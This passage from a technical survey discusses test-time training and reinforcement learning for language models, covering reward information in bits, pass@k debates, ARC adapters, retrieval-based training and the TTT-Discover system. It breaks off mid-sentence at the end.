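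A real attempt contains thousands of such irrelevant choices. Ordinary training averages over successes on many different problems, which helps separate these choices from the ones that matter, but a run on one hard problem may have only a handful of successes to average.

One remedy is to score each token separately, for example by comparing the model's predictions with a teacher model's. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that these scores can be misleading too, because some of the tokens on which the two models differ most may reflect only a difference in style. A checker's single number gives little information about individual steps, but it does measure success.

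### How much information a reward carries

The same difficulty can be expressed in bits. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, then on average a pass/fail result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, the maximum, and about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001. A failure at that rate is almost worthless (0.0014 bits) because it was nearly certain anyway. A success carries about 10 bits, but comes once in 1,000 attempts.

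Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares the information a model gets from rewards with what it gets in pre-training, where it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that already predicts text well has less left to learn, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives at most one bit. For long tasks that involve using a computer, Ord takes a million tokens as a reasonable guess. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

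For the problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the result of a 10,000-token attempt provides even less information, about a millionth of a bit per token.

Nottingham (2025), in *why don't we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, recounts the exchange that followed, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended Ord's case against reinforcement learning but also described how pre-training and longer reasoning can increase the information in each attempt. Both raise the success rate, and under the formula for H(p), a rise from 0.001 to 0.1 makes each result about 40 times as informative.

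Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, since a model may not learn everything available to it. A graded reward could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few. Bits also differ in value, since the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use, while the result of an attempt is always relevant to the task. He suspects that reinforcement learning works as well as it does because it teaches narrow skills in depth, and that it gives up breadth to do so. This would be a serious drawback for a general-purpose model, but it hardly matters for a model that has to solve one problem and is then discarded.

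### The reply that the bits are better aimed

According to Nottingham's summary, Daniel Paleka replies that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own best guesses rather than on human-written text, so the training data resemble what the model will produce in use. Researchers call this *on-policy* training. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) contrasts it with next-token prediction, which fits a fixed external dataset. Paleka also argues that the bits of information from a reward are directly relevant to the task.

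*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a self-described speculative post, accepts the second point but doubts that the first explains much. It reports that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, which pre-training cannot do. Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts is also on-policy and supplies a target for every token, yet the post says it works less well. The difference must then lie in the objective. On this account, most of the signal in next-token prediction comes from incidental wording, which is noise for the task, whereas a reward measures only success.

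The policy gradient complicates this explanation. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, it sums ∇log π(y) over the successful attempts, as does fine-tuning on them. At least for the first step, the two methods have the same objective up to a constant factor, and both reinforce every incidental token. The difference more likely comes from the baseline. It gives failures a negative weight, so the updates for choices that are equally common in successes and failures cancel out, as eventually happens with notation A. If so, failures are useful, but only alongside successes.

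According to both Patel and the post, pre-training must first bring the success rate to a workable level. Developers do this deliberately in *mid-training*, when they train the model on data similar to the desired behaviour before starting reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can then make the few remaining bits of change, but it could not teach a language from scratch. For an unsolved problem, developers can train the model on related material, but they have no successful solution to include.

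### The ideal result of training on a reward

Maximising the average reward without restriction can take a model far from where it started. Many algorithms therefore subtract a penalty, β times the *KL divergence* between the new policy π and the original policy π0:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)).

This is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty is

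π*(y) = π0(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective, which then equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

If a success has reward 1 and a failure 0, the formula multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to about 96% (odds of 22 to 1). An original success rate of zero stays at zero for any β, because the penalty for doing something π0 never does is infinite.

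The formula describes the best possible policy, but an algorithm has to find that policy from samples. The table compares the ideal with what 25,600 attempts by a frozen model would yield, the same number of attempts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used.

| Original success rate | Groups of 64 with a success | Chance of any success in 25,600 attempts | Ideal success rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
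| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | nearly 100% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 92% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering β to 0.05 would raise the ideal for the one-in-a-million problem from 2.2% to 99.8%, but it would not change the middle columns. In 97 or 98 of 100 such runs, every attempt would fail, so a pass/fail reward would give the algorithm no basis for favouring one attempt over another.

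Measuring the information needed leads to a similar estimate. Moving from a success rate of 0.1% to the ideal 96% is a KL divergence of only about 9 bits. At 0.011 bits per attempt, 1,000 attempts provide about 11 bits. The KL divergence and the information from rewards are not strictly interchangeable, but their similar size helps explain how a method with so little information can have such large effects. A model that is already close needs few bits, and collecting them takes about as many attempts as finding one success by chance.

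The ideal policy also keeps the relative probabilities of any two attempts with the same reward, so it only reweights what the model could already do. This reweighting can still turn a one-in-1,000 answer into the usual one. It differs from sharpening because it moves probability to answers that the checker rewards, whether or not the model favoured them.

### Whether rewards add abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than such reweighting in practice. Most measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a reliable checker, this is also the chance that best-of-N finds a solution when N = k.

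*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original versions caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

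An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Before training, a model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the rates are 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. In Yue and colleagues' data, training likewise increased both the number of problems with success rates near 100% and the number with a rate of zero.

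Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k at large k, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On 24 of 25 such problems from a school mathematics set, the original model had produced at least one sound derivation. They also measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's answers, and found them similar to answers the original tended to give. This second check covered only two problems, with 16 answers each, so it is weak evidence that training adds no new reasoning paths. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Training the original model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k tested.

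The ideal policy raises the success rate on every problem where that rate is above zero, so pass@k should go up for all k. The narrowing must therefore come from the training process, in which limited samples and shared weights let progress on one problem damage another. A penalty for leaving the original policy did not prevent this when Yue and colleagues tried one. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty hardly changed pass@1 and made pass@128 much lower.

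Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, this suggests a success rate of 1/8, at which pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot improve its pass@256 and may lower pass@256 on other problems. In their run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times but lost the ability to solve a larger number, so pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems.

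The claim that one success in eight attempts means pass@256 is saturated is too strong for very hard problems. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 is occasionally solved in eight attempts by luck, yet its pass@256 is only about 23%. The same arithmetic weakens the evidence for new abilities. Such a problem has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts, so the "unsolvable" problems in this experiment include some that the original model could solve occasionally, and ordinary reweighting could make those solvable.

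In a more informative intervention, they trained only on problems with no observed success, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A group-relative method would learn nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. But this study's checker gives −1 for a failure, and without the group's mean as a baseline, that lowers the probability of the failed attempts. On average this raises the probability of success, but when successes are rare, most of the probability taken from failed attempts goes to other failures. All-failed groups can therefore provide a training signal under some objectives, although it is weak.

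The clearest claim of a new ability comes from *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), which trained a model to navigate mazes from images. On mazes with two or more turns, the original model's success rate stayed at 0% even with 512 attempts per maze. After training, it reached about 10% on two-turn mazes. Zero successes in 512 attempts do not establish the paper's claim that the original model contained no valid solutions, since a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce the same result on a given maze 60% of the time. The rise to 10% is still a large practical change. The training set also contained shorter mazes that the original model could solve, so success on these may well have taught skills that carried over to the harder ones.

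Cai and colleagues report larger gains, but with help from a teacher. They identified the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the original models', whereas reinforcement learning alone left it 0.5 points below. Because the teacher's solutions add new information, the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding about imitation and provides little evidence about what rewards can achieve alone.

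*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into stages. Early training exploits solutions that already work and may narrow the range of solvable problems, while prolonged training explores more and can widen it. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the original.

### From many problems to one

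All these studies train on many problems and test on others. A test-time run has only one problem, so it lacks the easier ones that probably helped in the mazes. If every attempt fails, no other problem in the batch can move the weights in a useful direction. Practice problems similar to the test problem could do so, if someone can find or generate them and the model solves some of them.

The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured matters a great deal at test time if it affects different approaches to the same problem, and less if it affects only other problems. Training for average reward favours an approach that reliably scores fairly well over one that usually fails but occasionally sets a record. Test-time runs are also short: Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained for 50 steps, against 832 for one of the coding models that Yue and colleagues tested. Nobody in this dispute has tested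 whether the two-stage account also holds for a single problem, but if it does, such a short run may end before the model begins to explore.

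## Experiments that train on examples and text at test time

Solved examples and ordinary text provide a target for every token, so a model can learn from them before it produces its first correct answer. The difficulty is finding material relevant to the test case. Researchers have taken it from the puzzle itself, from large databases, from the wording of the question and from practice questions that the model writes.

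### One adapter for each ARC puzzle

An ARC puzzle has two to seven solved pairs of grids, and each grid measures up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. The solver may submit two answers, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Akyürek and colleagues create training exercises by leaving out one solved pair at a time, and create more by transforming the grids.

A puzzle's rule might be to draw a red line from every blue cell to the top edge. If the program rotates all the grids 90 degrees clockwise, the model gets a new exercise with a related rule, in which the lines run to the right edge. Swapping red and green gives another. The program also mirrors the grids, shifts them by up to four cells and doubles their resolution. The program can do all this without being given the rule, because it makes the same change to both grids of every pair.

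In each exercise, the model has to predict the hidden grid. It also predicts the second grid of each visible example after the first, given the examples before it. Training makes two passes through at most 250 exercises in batches of two, so it takes at most 250 gradient steps. On one Nvidia A100 graphics card, training and answering took about 12 hours for 100 puzzles, or about seven minutes each.

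The adapted model then answers the actual question in six versions: the original, two rotations and three flips. For each version, the program presents the solved pairs in two orders. It then reverses the rotations and flips in the predicted grids and votes in two stages, first choosing up to three candidates per version and then the two most frequent candidates overall. Voting probably helps because the model writes a grid row by row, so its mistakes depend on the grid's orientation, while a correct answer is the same from every version.

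On the 400 public validation puzzles, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 18.3% after fine-tuning on synthetic puzzles, and 47.1% with the full test-time procedure. Akyürek and colleagues also applied their procedure to another team's fine-tuned model of the same size, from a system called BARC. It scored 53.0%, compared with 39.3% with BARC's own form of test-time training. They then added BARC's program synthesiser, which searches for a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The combined system scored 61.9% according to the abstract and 62.8% according to the results table, close to the human average of 60.2%. Frozen models have since done much better, and the same table already lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%.

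The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles that the ARC challenge's organisers keep for outside submissions. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles and that Llama may have seen public puzzles during pretraining. Both would inflate the public score, so 47.5% is the better estimate of how the system handles unfamiliar puzzles.

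### How much of the ARC score comes from the training

The widely quoted sixfold improvement comes from a model with 1 billion weights on the 80-puzzle sample. The paper reports a rise from 5% to 29%, but these numbers are almost certainly counts of solved puzzles, because it also describes a loss of 11 puzzles as a 38% drop, and 11 is 38% of 29. If so, accuracy rose from about 6% to 36%. The 8-billion-weight model improved by a factor of 2.6 on all 400 puzzles.

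Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time. They ran similar comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks.

| Variant | ARC puzzles solved, of 80 | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no test-time training | 5 | 50.5% |
| Full method | 29 | 57.8% |
| Training on single pairs, without other examples in the prompt | 18 | 51.5% |
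| No grid transformations in training | 13 | not applicable |
| No reordering of the examples | not given | 55.7% |
| Loss on the hidden answer only | 26 | 54.4% |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 | above 57.8% |

Removing the hand-made transformations hurt the ARC result more than removing any other part in the table, reducing the number of puzzles solved from 29 to 13. The transformations rely on human knowledge that an ARC rule usually still makes sense after a rotation or a change of colours. A person facing a new kind of problem may not know which changes leave it intact.

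Fine-tuning before the test also matters. The training puzzles came from programs that generate variants of ARC's public training puzzles, and from 6,426 further programs that GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote. The model had therefore been trained on the format and many typical rules before it was given any test puzzle. Replacing the researchers' own fine-tuned model with BARC's raised the score from 47.1% to 53.0% with the same test-time procedure. Models fine-tuned on different mixtures of puzzles scored about the same while frozen but diverged after test-time training, so the fine-tuning data also affected how well a model could adapt later. Leaving out the puzzles from GPT-4 and GPT-4o improved the final result.

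The contribution of voting is harder to isolate. Voting improved the results markedly and came close to an ideal selector that always picks the right answer when it is among the candidates. The 47.1% result includes voting, but the 18.3% baseline apparently does not, so the 28.8-point difference measures the combined effect of training, transformed inputs and voting. A frozen model with the same transformed inputs and voting would be a fairer baseline.

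The single-pair variant provides better evidence that the training itself helps. It trains on the same solved pairs but shows the model only one at a time, and it solved 11 fewer puzzles. The content of the pairs therefore explains only part of the benefit. The model also seems to get better at inferring a rule from several examples, which is what the final question tests.

### The same method without puzzle-specific aids

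The BIG-Bench Hard experiment is a partial control for these doubts, because Akyürek and colleagues used no fine-tuning on similar tasks, no transformations and no voting. For each task they drew ten solved examples at random, trained an adapter on leave-one-out exercises made from 40 shuffles of those examples, and tested it on the remaining questions, usually 240. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, averaged over five random draws. The standard error was about 0.2 points for each figure, so the random choice of examples is unlikely to explain the gain.

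Results varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose by at least 5 points on nine of the 27 tasks and by 2 to 5 points on three. It moved by less than 2 points either way on 13, and the other two got worse. The largest gains, of 20 to 50 points, came on tasks such as closing a sequence of brackets correctly and picking a humorous one-letter change to a name. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the method suits tasks with a hidden regularity and does little for those that require step-by-step calculation, but they describe the question as open.

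The models in these experiments answered without writing out any reasoning. Current models usually reason before they answer, and a model that can work through a bracket sequence step by step may gain less from training on ten examples. The comparison shows that a model of this size that answers immediately can gain more from ten examples by training on them than by only seeing them in the prompt.

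Whether a shared adapter works well depends on the tasks. ARC puzzles look alike, so training on many at once probably mixes up their rules. BIG-Bench Hard tasks come with different instructions, and training on one can help with another, as when practice on ordering five objects helps with ordering three. But a shared adapter needs the whole test collection in advance, which isn't available when a single new problem arrives.

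### Training on retrieved text

If a question comes without solved examples, a system can look for related material elsewhere. Hardt and Sun train a model on the passages from the Pile that are most similar to the test passage. A separate language model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers, and the system finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the test passage. With the index spread over 180 servers, a search took a little over a second.

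The score is again bits per byte of test text, so lower is better. For GPT-2-Large, a model with 774 million weights, training on 50 neighbours reduced the score from 1.07 to 0.85 over the whole Pile and from 1.95 to 0.51 on computer code from GitHub. The table compares this with other ways of using additional text.

| Method, with GPT-2-Large | Whole Pile | GitHub code |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.07 | 1.95 |
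| Neighbours in the prompt | 1.06 | 1.88 |
| Mixing in the neighbours' word frequencies | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Dynamic evaluation on the first half of the passage | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| Training on the neighbours | 0.85 | 0.51 |

The GitHub result should be interpreted cautiously because the baseline in the third row achieves about 60% of the improvement without changing the weights. It only mixes 2% of the neighbours' token frequencies into the model's predictions. GPT-2 had seen little code, so it probably gave almost no probability to symbols that are common in programs, and a rough count of those symbols corrects much of the error. The second row is also a weak comparison, since GPT-2 can read only about 1,000 tokens at once, which leaves little room for neighbours.

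Hardt and Sun used the entire test passage as the search query, including the text the model had to predict. To check whether this leaked information, they repeated the experiment with the small GPT-2, searching with the first half of each passage and scoring only the second. Bits per byte hardly changed, going from 82% to 83% of the frozen model's. They also point out that they tested only text prediction, which does not show whether the model can do anything new.

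Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours and obtained similar gains for GPT-2. For the small GPT-2 model, bits per byte fell to 51% of the original on GitHub and 68% on proceedings of the European Parliament, but only to 93% on Wikipedia and 96% on books. GPT-Neo, which had already trained on the Pile, did worse after the procedure on the parliamentary proceedings (113%) and very slightly worse on mathematics exercises (101%). It improved only on GitHub, to 73%.

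If test-time training helped only by freeing a model's limited capacity to specialise, GPT-Neo should have benefited from rereading relevant passages in all three collections. The results suggest that most of the GPT-2 models' improvement came from text they had not seen before. Only GPT-Neo's GitHub result, which Hardt and Sun had also found (75%), supports the capacity argument.

Zhou and colleagues also timed the small GPT-2 on an older, less powerful graphics card. One test passage took 13 seconds for Wikipedia but more than 12 minutes for books, because a retrieved book consists of many chunks and the model trains on all of them.

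### Choosing passages that add information

The passages nearest to a question can be redundant. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking how old the basketball player Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. The two nearest sentences give his age and his date of birth, so the second adds almost nothing. SIFT, the paper's selection rule, picks the sentence about his age and one about his children.

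SIFT estimates how uncertain the answer to a prompt x* remains after training on a set of passages. With embeddings of length 1, the estimate is

σ² = 1 − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k.

The vector k contains the inner product of each chosen passage with the prompt, the matrix K contains the inner products of the chosen passages with each other, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. At each step, SIFT adds the passage that reduces σ² the most.

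Suppose the prompt has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), where the first number stands for age and the second for children. Two sentences about age both have the embedding (1, 0), and a sentence about children has (0, 1). Their inner products with the prompt are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so nearest-neighbour search selects the two sentences about age. With λ = 0.01, the first of them reduces σ² from 1 to 0.366, and the second reduces it only to 0.363. Adding the sentence about children instead of the second sentence about age reduces σ² to 0.01.

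If the database in this example contained only sentences about age, σ² could never fall below 0.36, however many the system used. Hübotter and colleagues call this remainder the irreducible uncertainty and prove that SIFT approaches it as it selects more passages. They expect it to be negligible for a large and varied database, but this does not hold for a question that nobody has answered.

In the experiments, SIFT chose 50 passages from the 200 nearest, and the model took one gradient step on each. Across the Pile, this reduced the bits per byte of a small GPT-2 to 73.5% of the frozen model's, compared with 78.3% when it trained on the 50 nearest neighbours. Most of this roughly five-point average advantage comes from a few collections. SIFT reached 53.8% against 84.9% on descriptions of medical research grants, 62.9% against 80.3% on US patents, and 30.0% against 42.1% on GitHub. There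 was no difference on court opinions and mathematics exercises.

Hübotter and colleagues also trained a model on the single nearest passage 50 times, as might happen if a database were full of duplicates. This raised bits per byte to 133.3% of the frozen model's, much worse than no training. SIFT can choose a passage more than once, but does so only when repetition lowers its estimate of the uncertainty.

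Newer models also improved. After this training, Phi-3 with 3.8 billion weights did better than the frozen 14-billion-weight version and Gemma-2 with 27 billion. The larger models apparently worked without the retrieved passages, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from training on the passages rather than just having access to them. A more direct comparison put the same passages in the prompt instead. Training did at least as well overall, and its advantage exceeded 25% on mathematics and code, although the prompts included only as many passages as would fit.

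A system can also use the uncertainty estimate to determine when to stop training. The estimate's correlation with the model's error was about 0.4, which is modest but enough to save computation on prompts where further training would help little. The estimate relies only on embeddings, so the system can calculate it without the answer.

### Training on the questions alone

In *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a LoRA adapter to predict the text of the test questions, without using solved examples or a database. Their method, TLM, lowers the perplexity of the input. They hope that a model that predicts the text of medical questions better will also answer them better.

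This hope depends on the gradients for the question and the answer pointing in broadly the same direction, which is the condition from the theory of substitute losses. Hu and Zhang's team checked this using known answers and found that the inner product of the two gradients was not negative in 98.75% of 400 batches of 50 question-answer pairs. But averaging over 50 pairs from specialised fields mainly tests whether learning the language of a field helps with answers in that field. It does not show that training on one question helps the model answer that question.

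TLM skips questions that the model already predicts well and trains only on those with a perplexity above e³, about 20. It weights each of these in proportion to its perplexity. Hu and colleagues found that training on very predictable questions could make results worse.

In the main experiments, the model trained on a field's pooled test questions before its evaluation. Another experiment used an online version, which updates the model once per 100 questions as they arrive. The scores in the table are for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They measure the overlap in wording between the model's answers and reference answers, from 0 to 1.

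| Field | Frozen | Trained on the pooled questions | Updated as questions arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

In medicine and finance, most of the gain disappears in the online version, partly because the model has hardly adapted when it answers the first questions, and because it made about a third as many updates. The online version is also the more realistic setting, and a single question that arrives alone would provide even less to train on. A higher overlap score does not necessarily mean a more accurate answer, since the answer may only be closer to the reference in vocabulary or length.

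Tests with exact answers gave mixed results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-weight model rose from 76.1% to 80.7%, while Llama 2 with 13 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion each gained about half a percentage point. A Llama model with 3 billion weights rose from 77.6% to 91.0%. Nothing in the method explains why the smallest model gained so much more than the others, and this result needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it. The summary's claim of at least 20% improvement on specialised fields is slightly too strong, since Llama 2 gained about 16% in finance.

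The experiments provide clear evidence against one alternative, which is to train a model to be more confident in its own output. Such methods, originally developed for image classifiers, often ruined the language models. One reduced the 8-billion-weight model's geography score from 0.245 to 0.078. A model can become more confident without any outside information, whereas a real question at least contains text that someone else wrote.

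### Practice questions written by the model

*Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* tests a method called *test-time self-improvement* on questions that require a model to choose the right software function and call it correctly. If the model's two most likely choices are too close in probability, it writes one similar question with an answer, trains a LoRA adapter on that pair and then answers the original question. The program resets the weights before the next question.

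Training raised the average accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on four benchmarks from 54.7% to 60.1%. A majority vote over five answers from the frozen model reached 58.1%, more than half of that gain. When both versions used the majority vote, training added 3.9 points. The practice question therefore seems to help beyond the effect of extra sampling, but by less than the initial 5.4-point gain.

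The paper explains the effect as sharpening, meaning that training makes the model more likely to use relevant knowledge it already has. It acknowledges that self-made practice cannot teach the model something it has never learned. In support of this explanation, the average rose only to 61.1% when GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model, wrote the practice questions. Better questions should have made a larger difference if the small model's main problem had been missing knowledge. The practice questions may simply remind the model of the required format.

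On SealTool, a benchmark with 294 test questions, the method reached 72.4%, compared with 70.2% for conventional fine-tuning on about 13,000 official training examples. Only 190 questions triggered an update, so the paper counts this as 68 times fewer training samples. The method may not use less computation, however, because the system has to generate an example and train a separate adapter for each of these questions while the user waits.

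The SealTool experiments also call into question the role of uncertainty. Training only on the 104 questions the model was confident about still raised accuracy from about 66.5% to 70.1%. Because the weights reset after each question, adding the gains from the 190 uncertain and 104 confident questions to the starting accuracy should give about 76%, but training on all 294 gave 73.5%. The gap is seven questions and could be chance, but it is large compared with some of the differences the paper interprets, such as the two-point advantage over conventional fine-tuning.

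### Weight updates as memory for long texts

Fast weights act as a model's memory of what it has just read. Feng and colleagues adapt Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, to contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel. The model first needs a period of additional training to learn to use the updates. At test time, it processes the text in chunks, and chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. After each chunk, it changes one weight matrix in certain layers, adding

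η v zᵀ

for every token. Here z is the layer's internal activation at that token, v is a vector that represents what comes next, and η is the step size.

Suppose a report mentions early on that the archive is in room 214. At the word "room", the update stores z, which reflects the context, paired with v, which stands for "214". If a similar phrase about the archive appears 80,000 tokens later, it produces an activation z′ close to z. Multiplying the stored matrix by z′ gives η v(zᵀz′), a scaled copy of the vector for "214", which raises the probability of that number. Earlier methods stored a representation of the current word, so they would have returned "room".

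Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised layer in which the vectors for different words are nearly perpendicular. The right word's expected score rises by at least ηc²a, while any other word's changes by at most ηεa. Here c² is a lower bound on the squared length of a word's vector, a is a measure of the similarity between the two contexts, and ε bounds the overlap between different words. With c² = 1 and ε = 0.05, the right word gains at least 20 times as much as any other can. Feng and colleagues also report that models pretrained from scratch with these updates, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, consistently outperformed models using competing test-time training methods.

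The proof assumes that the answer has already appeared in the text after a similar cue. This is reasonable for finding a room number in a report, but the answer to an unfamiliar problem usually appears nowhere in the input. Better recall could help indirectly, for instance if a long manual explains a technique the model must then apply, but a long-context score cannot distinguish this from looking up a fact. An ARC puzzle fits into a short prompt with all its examples, and frozen models that could read every cell still failed to find the rule.

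## Experiments with rewards from a reliable checker

TTT-Discover, a system Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented in January 2026, trains a model on the scores of attempts at an open problem. A score might be the running time of a piece of code or the bound that a mathematical construction proves. One of their experiments separates the effect of training from that of reusing earlier solutions.

### How TTT-Discover works

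Each problem consists of a written description and a program that scores candidate solutions. The score has to be graded rather than pass/fail, and a candidate that breaks the rules gets 0. The paper defines a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best one known.

The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and only a LoRA adapter changes during the run. At each of 50 steps, the system picks eight starting solutions from its archive and samples 64 attempts to improve on each. It runs and scores all 512 attempts, adds the best to the archive and takes one gradient step. The model reasons before writing code in each attempt. In the programming problems this code is the solution, while in the mathematical problems it runs for up to ten minutes to construct the solution.

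Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept nearly all settings the same across problems. They estimate the cost at about $500 per problem, assuming the model writes 16,000 tokens per attempt, which comes to roughly 410 million tokens in total.

### Objections to the ordinary method

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that naive test-time reinforcement learning is badly suited to discovery because it maximises the average reward, starts every attempt from scratch, and tends to converge on safe answers.

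Average reward matters for a model that people will use many times, but a discovery run needs to beat the record only once. Suppose the fastest known kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) takes 2,000 microseconds. One approach reliably produces kernels that take 2,100. Another produces kernels that take 1,900 one time in ten and 4,000 otherwise. If the reward is 1,000 divided by the runtime, the reliable approach averages 0.48 and the risky one 0.28. Training for average reward therefore favours the approach that never sets a record, even though 64 risky attempts would almost certainly set one.

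Another criticism in the paper is that 2,000 and 1,900 microseconds earn nearly the same reward (0.50 and 0.53 here). This criticism is weaker because GRPO's scaling magnifies small differences when all the rewards are close together.

Starting from scratch limits how much an attempt can achieve. In most of the experiments, the prompt and reasoning together had to fit within 26,000 tokens. A model that starts from nothing has to use that space to rediscover every earlier improvement before it can add a new one. With state reuse, the model starts from an earlier solution, so improvements can build up over many steps.

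Models settle on safe answers partly because they are trained to maximise average reward. As one approach becomes more probable, the model samples the others less often and may miss one that would eventually lead to better solutions. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, observed this narrowing in small runs of TTT-Discover. After six rounds of training, 82% to 93% of the valid solutions to each of four mathematical problems used the same kind of algorithm. The remedies in TTT-Discover evidently do not prevent the narrowing, at least in short runs with few attempts.

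### An objective that favours the best attempt

TTT-Discover replaces the average reward with an *entropic objective*:

J = log E[e^(βR)].

E is the average over the model's attempts, R is the reward, and β is a positive number that controls how much extra weight high rewards receive. The objective ranks policies by their average reward when β is close to 0, and by the best reward they can produce when β is very large. In the kernel example, the risky approach scores higher on this objective once β exceeds about 46.

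The gradient has the same form as the ordinary policy gradient, except that the advantage of an attempt y is now w(y) − 1, where

w(y) = e^(βR(y)) / E[e^(βR)].

The table gives the advantages of four attempts from the same starting solution, with an average reward of 0.7.

| Reward | Average reward, no scaling | GRPO | Entropic, β = 2 | Entropic, β = 6.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.07 | −0.38 | −0.88 |
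| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.53 | −0.24 | −0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.55 |
| 1.0 | +0.30 | +1.60 | +0.69 | +2.20 |

GRPO enlarges all the differences in proportion. The entropic objective changes the proportions, so that with β = 6.6 even the second-best attempt has a clearly negative advantage. (The actual program leaves each attempt out of its own average, which raises the best attempt's advantage further.)

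Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one value of β for a whole run. Late in training, all the attempts may be good and differ only slightly. With rewards of 0.505, 0.506, 0.507 and 0.510, β = 2 gives the best attempt an advantage of only 0.006. A very large β would solve this, but early in training it would let a few outliers dominate the update and make it unstable.

TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each group of attempts. It raises β until the weights' KL divergence from equal weights reaches ln 2, the same value as when all the weight is divided equally among half of the attempts. For the rewards in the table, this gives β ≈ 6.6. For the four closely spaced rewards, it gives a β about 100 times as large and exactly the same advantages as in the last column.

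No choice of β helps if every attempt gets the same score, so a pass/fail problem that the model never solves still provides no signal. The paper leaves such problems to future work. One approach is self-distillation, in which a model learns to match the predictions it makes when the prompt contains extra information.

### Choosing which solution to build on

The system has to divide its attempts between improving the current best solution and developing others that may eventually overtake it. It gives each solution s in the archive the score

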